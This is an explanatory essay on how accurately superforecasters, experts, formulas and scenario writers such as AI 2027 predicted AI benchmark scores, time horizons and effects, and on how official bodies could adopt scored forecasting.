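| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these were four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' Brier score would be 0.82 and the experts' 0.58, against 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Four questions is a small sample, and they overlap so much that one mistake about language models could have made all four forecasts inaccurate. Still, the superforecasters' strong record in geopolitics evidently did not keep them from missing a fast trend in a field they did not follow.

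Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individuals failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate, but even it showed no advantage over extending the trend. An official body that cannot afford a tournament could therefore do fairly well by extending the current trend, at least on questions that have one.

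The forecasters made the opposite error about green technology, overestimating progress. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Those machines have to be financed and built, so this question is more like one about deployment.

### The expert panel

The institute now surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 people at policy think tanks. The panel is due to run for three years, so the institute can track how the same people's views change.

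Its early results on capability repeat the pattern of 2022. In the fourth survey, the median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard competitive programming, to be 14% in 2026. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports that experts in the second survey gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2030. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution within a year of that survey. One result is weak evidence that the 20% forecast was too low, but it is consistent with the other results.

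The clearest question about agents concerns METR's time horizon. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest task that any model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview (Naam puts the same model at about four hours). METR's estimate already exceeded the public's forecast for December and was close to the other two.

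By November, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take about a working week. If that figure is for a 50% success rate, and the horizon at 80% is five to ten times shorter, as the OECD assumed, then Astra's 80% horizon is between four and eight hours. The median expert did not expect an 80% horizon of eight hours until 2030. Superforecasters expected it in 2028, so they now predicted faster progress than the experts did, although in 2022 they had been much more sceptical. They may have learned from having their earlier misses scored, but the two groups of superforecasters may not contain the same people.

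The panel is fairly cautious about deployment. Aigazine reports that the panel expects AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4%. The McKinsey Global Institute's midpoint forecast is that machines will take over 27% of hours by then, which is a much bigger change than assisting with them.

The panel's forecasts are also easy to misread. Experts predicted that in 2030, 23% of the panel would say AI progress had been "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would give almost no chance to a majority choosing it. A blogger called titotal explained the mistake, and the institute's *Introducing LEAP* acknowledges the correction. Aigazine still describes the figure as 23% odds.

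### Predicting test scores with a formula

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a statistical model to predict how agents would score on three tests at the start of 2026. They started from Elo ratings, which come from people comparing two chatbots' answers and choosing the better one. The best models' ratings had risen in nearly a straight line over time, so they extended the line:

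rating = c × date + d

They then converted the rating into a test score with an S-shaped curve, because a score cannot pass 100%:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × rating + b))

To check the method, they fitted it to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones on six other tests. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points, though some of these trials involved predicting only two months ahead.

They published low forecasts, for agents with simple tools, and high forecasts, for agents that developers had carefully tuned to the test. The best published scores should be compared with the high forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives those scores for the end of 2025, along with the median forecasts of 421 people surveyed about a year earlier.

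| Test | Pimpale and colleagues | Median of 421 people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a strong human result) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The formula was 6 points too high on software and 16 too low on security, errors not much larger than its earlier trials suggested. It did badly on RE-Bench, where the people surveyed were almost exactly right. Pimpale and colleagues had no scores from carefully tuned agents for that test, and warned that their forecast might be too low. They had also fitted the formula mostly to models from before developers began training models to reason at length. Some of the people surveyed knew how well the first models trained this way had done.

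They expected agents to match the human result on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents matched it by the end of 2025, inside the interval, but a range of nearly eight years is of little use for planning a budget.

### Forecasts from people close to the measurements

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, came third among the 421 people in that survey. On 14 January 2026, Cotra published predictions for the end of the year. The longest 50% time horizon was then just under five hours. Cotra's median for December was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

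METR then estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. In a follow-up on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very imprecise, but Cotra also pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months.

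If GPT-6 Astra's working week means 40 hours, Cotra was right that 24 hours was too low. But 40 hours is at the top of the January range and well short of 100. Unless a much better result appears this month, the correction will have overshot by more than the original forecast undershot. This is also true in doublings, which suit this kind of growth better than hours, since 40 hours is 0.7 doublings above 24 and 1.3 below 100.

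METR's own staff were also too cautious. In an informal poll in late 2025, when the longest measured horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, they gave on average a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. If both have happened, the Brier score is 0.30. That is slightly worse than answering 50% to both questions, but only a dozen people voted, and the two questions are nearly the same. The staff were right to doubt that METR would have a comparable measure to report. They put the chance at only about 60%, and METR did have to change its tasks in November.

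Cotra also listed five things that AI would probably be able to do by the end of 2026 and five that it probably would not, with about 80% confidence in each. If that confidence is well calibrated, about eight of the ten predictions should be right, so even one forecaster's yearly list gives some evidence about calibration. Cotra predicted that AI probably would not be able to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The proofs that OpenAI released in September and October very probably prove that prediction wrong.

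### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent in 2027. It doesn't give the story a probability, and events move faster than its writers' median expectation, but it includes many numerical predictions for specific dates. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the pace of actual events with the pace in the story. For the predictions it could quantify, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

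That average depends on the method. When the graders counted every prediction equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the graders preferred to average by category. The predicted time horizon also had two versions, because the original graph contained an error. METR's measurements were running at 66% of the pace predicted by the graph, but slightly ahead of the pace predicted by the model behind it.

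Members of the AI Futures Project moved their expected dates later during 2025, as scored forecasters should when events lag behind their forecasts. They then moved the dates about a year and a half earlier after better results from coding agents, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no further change and somewhat more confidence.

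Less than three months later they changed their minds again. METR had found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the story. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of this happening by November was below 4%. All of them now expect AI to overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

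The August forecast may be more accurate than it looks, because METR's range for the total speed-up went down to 1.3, and at that value the AI-driven part would be far smaller. Others had also expected a smaller speed-up. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Mowshowitz thinks other people are now overreacting, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

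Scoring has made these forecasters unusually open about their mistakes, but their forecasts are still unstable. A government that adopted their August dates would have had to rewrite its plan in November.

### Errors about tests and errors about effects

Forecasters have usually underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, though the gap has narrowed. Forecasts in the 2022 tournament were far too low. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that participants in an earlier competition on the forecasting site Metaculus also underestimated progress on benchmarks. The 421 people surveyed for 2025 were close on most tests. Their only large error was on Cybench, where their forecast was 20 points too low. They were an unusual group, since half expected machines to do every human job better and more cheaply by 2030.

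Forecasters have underestimated some of AI's effects and overestimated others. The same 421 people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI attributes part of the error to an outdated starting figure in the survey, but most people would still have predicted $19 billion or less with a correct one. They overestimated public concern. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

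*AI 2027*'s least accurate prediction was how much AI would speed up research. The blog Second Thoughts points out that, by the graders' own estimate, the speed-up at the end of 2025 was only 17% of what was predicted, and that test scores and data centres had raised the overall grade to 65%. A member of the project replied that revenue has since passed the predicted level. That does not fully answer the criticism, because revenue shows that customers are paying for AI but is weak evidence of how much work they trust it to do alone.

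One reason for the mismatch is that agents' ability depends so much on the kind of task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author admits having expected the time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times METR's figure, when it turned out to be around 20 times. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, it was two or three times shorter than METR's. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks by a factor of more than 100. Even a perfect forecast of test results could therefore lead someone to overestimate or underestimate what agents can do in offices.

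### What an official body could copy

The easiest change would be to attach a probability to every dated claim and publish the results when the date arrives. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has done the second part since 2018. Its editors end each edition with about ten predictions for the next year and grade them in the following one. Of 69 graded so far, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. The editors grade their own predictions, but they publish the verdicts, so anyone can dispute them.

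Scenario writers could add questions that resolve early. In October 2025, for example, the OECD could have asked its nine experts how likely METR was to report, within a year, a time horizon above the stall scenario's 2030 ceiling. By now it could have compared the accuracy of their median answer with that of a simple extension of the trend. A similar question about deployment, such as the share of firms using AI in an official survey, would have allowed forecasts of capabilities and deployment to be scored separately.

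The time required is the least serious objection to scored forecasting. If 30 people answer 20 questions every three months and spend ten minutes on each, that is 400 hours of work a year. Writing the questions is harder, because the writer has to foresee how a survey might change or a test might become too easy. Most of the benefit also comes late. Three years after the 2022 tournament, its organisers could score fewer than a quarter of the questions.

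Political exposure is a more serious problem. A ministry that gives a 20% chance to large job losses will be criticised for failing to foresee them if they happen, while a forecast of 60% would itself attract news coverage. Officials can avoid some of this by keeping the probabilities internal, as the Canadian analysts did, and publishing only the overall score later. The British government has run an internal forecasting platform for officials, Cosmic Bazaar, since 2020, so this is feasible. But the American agencies closed their internal prediction market that same year, after about a decade, and few people inside an organisation are likely to support keeping a record of who was wrong.

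Forecasts on some important questions cannot be scored. Nobody will be able to observe how many frauds would have happened without a new liability law, or agree on the year in which office workers began to lose skills by relying on their agents. The institute's panel tries to get around this by asking people to predict what the panel will later conclude. Those predictions can be scored, although the panel as a whole can be wrong.

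The 2022 tournament gives officials little basis for using forecasters' accuracy on the questions that can be scored to decide whom to believe about the rest. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the first 38 questions and their views on the risks of the coming century, so the best short-term forecasters did not lean towards either side. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030 and will show whether the people who were accurate over two or three years are also accurate over eight.
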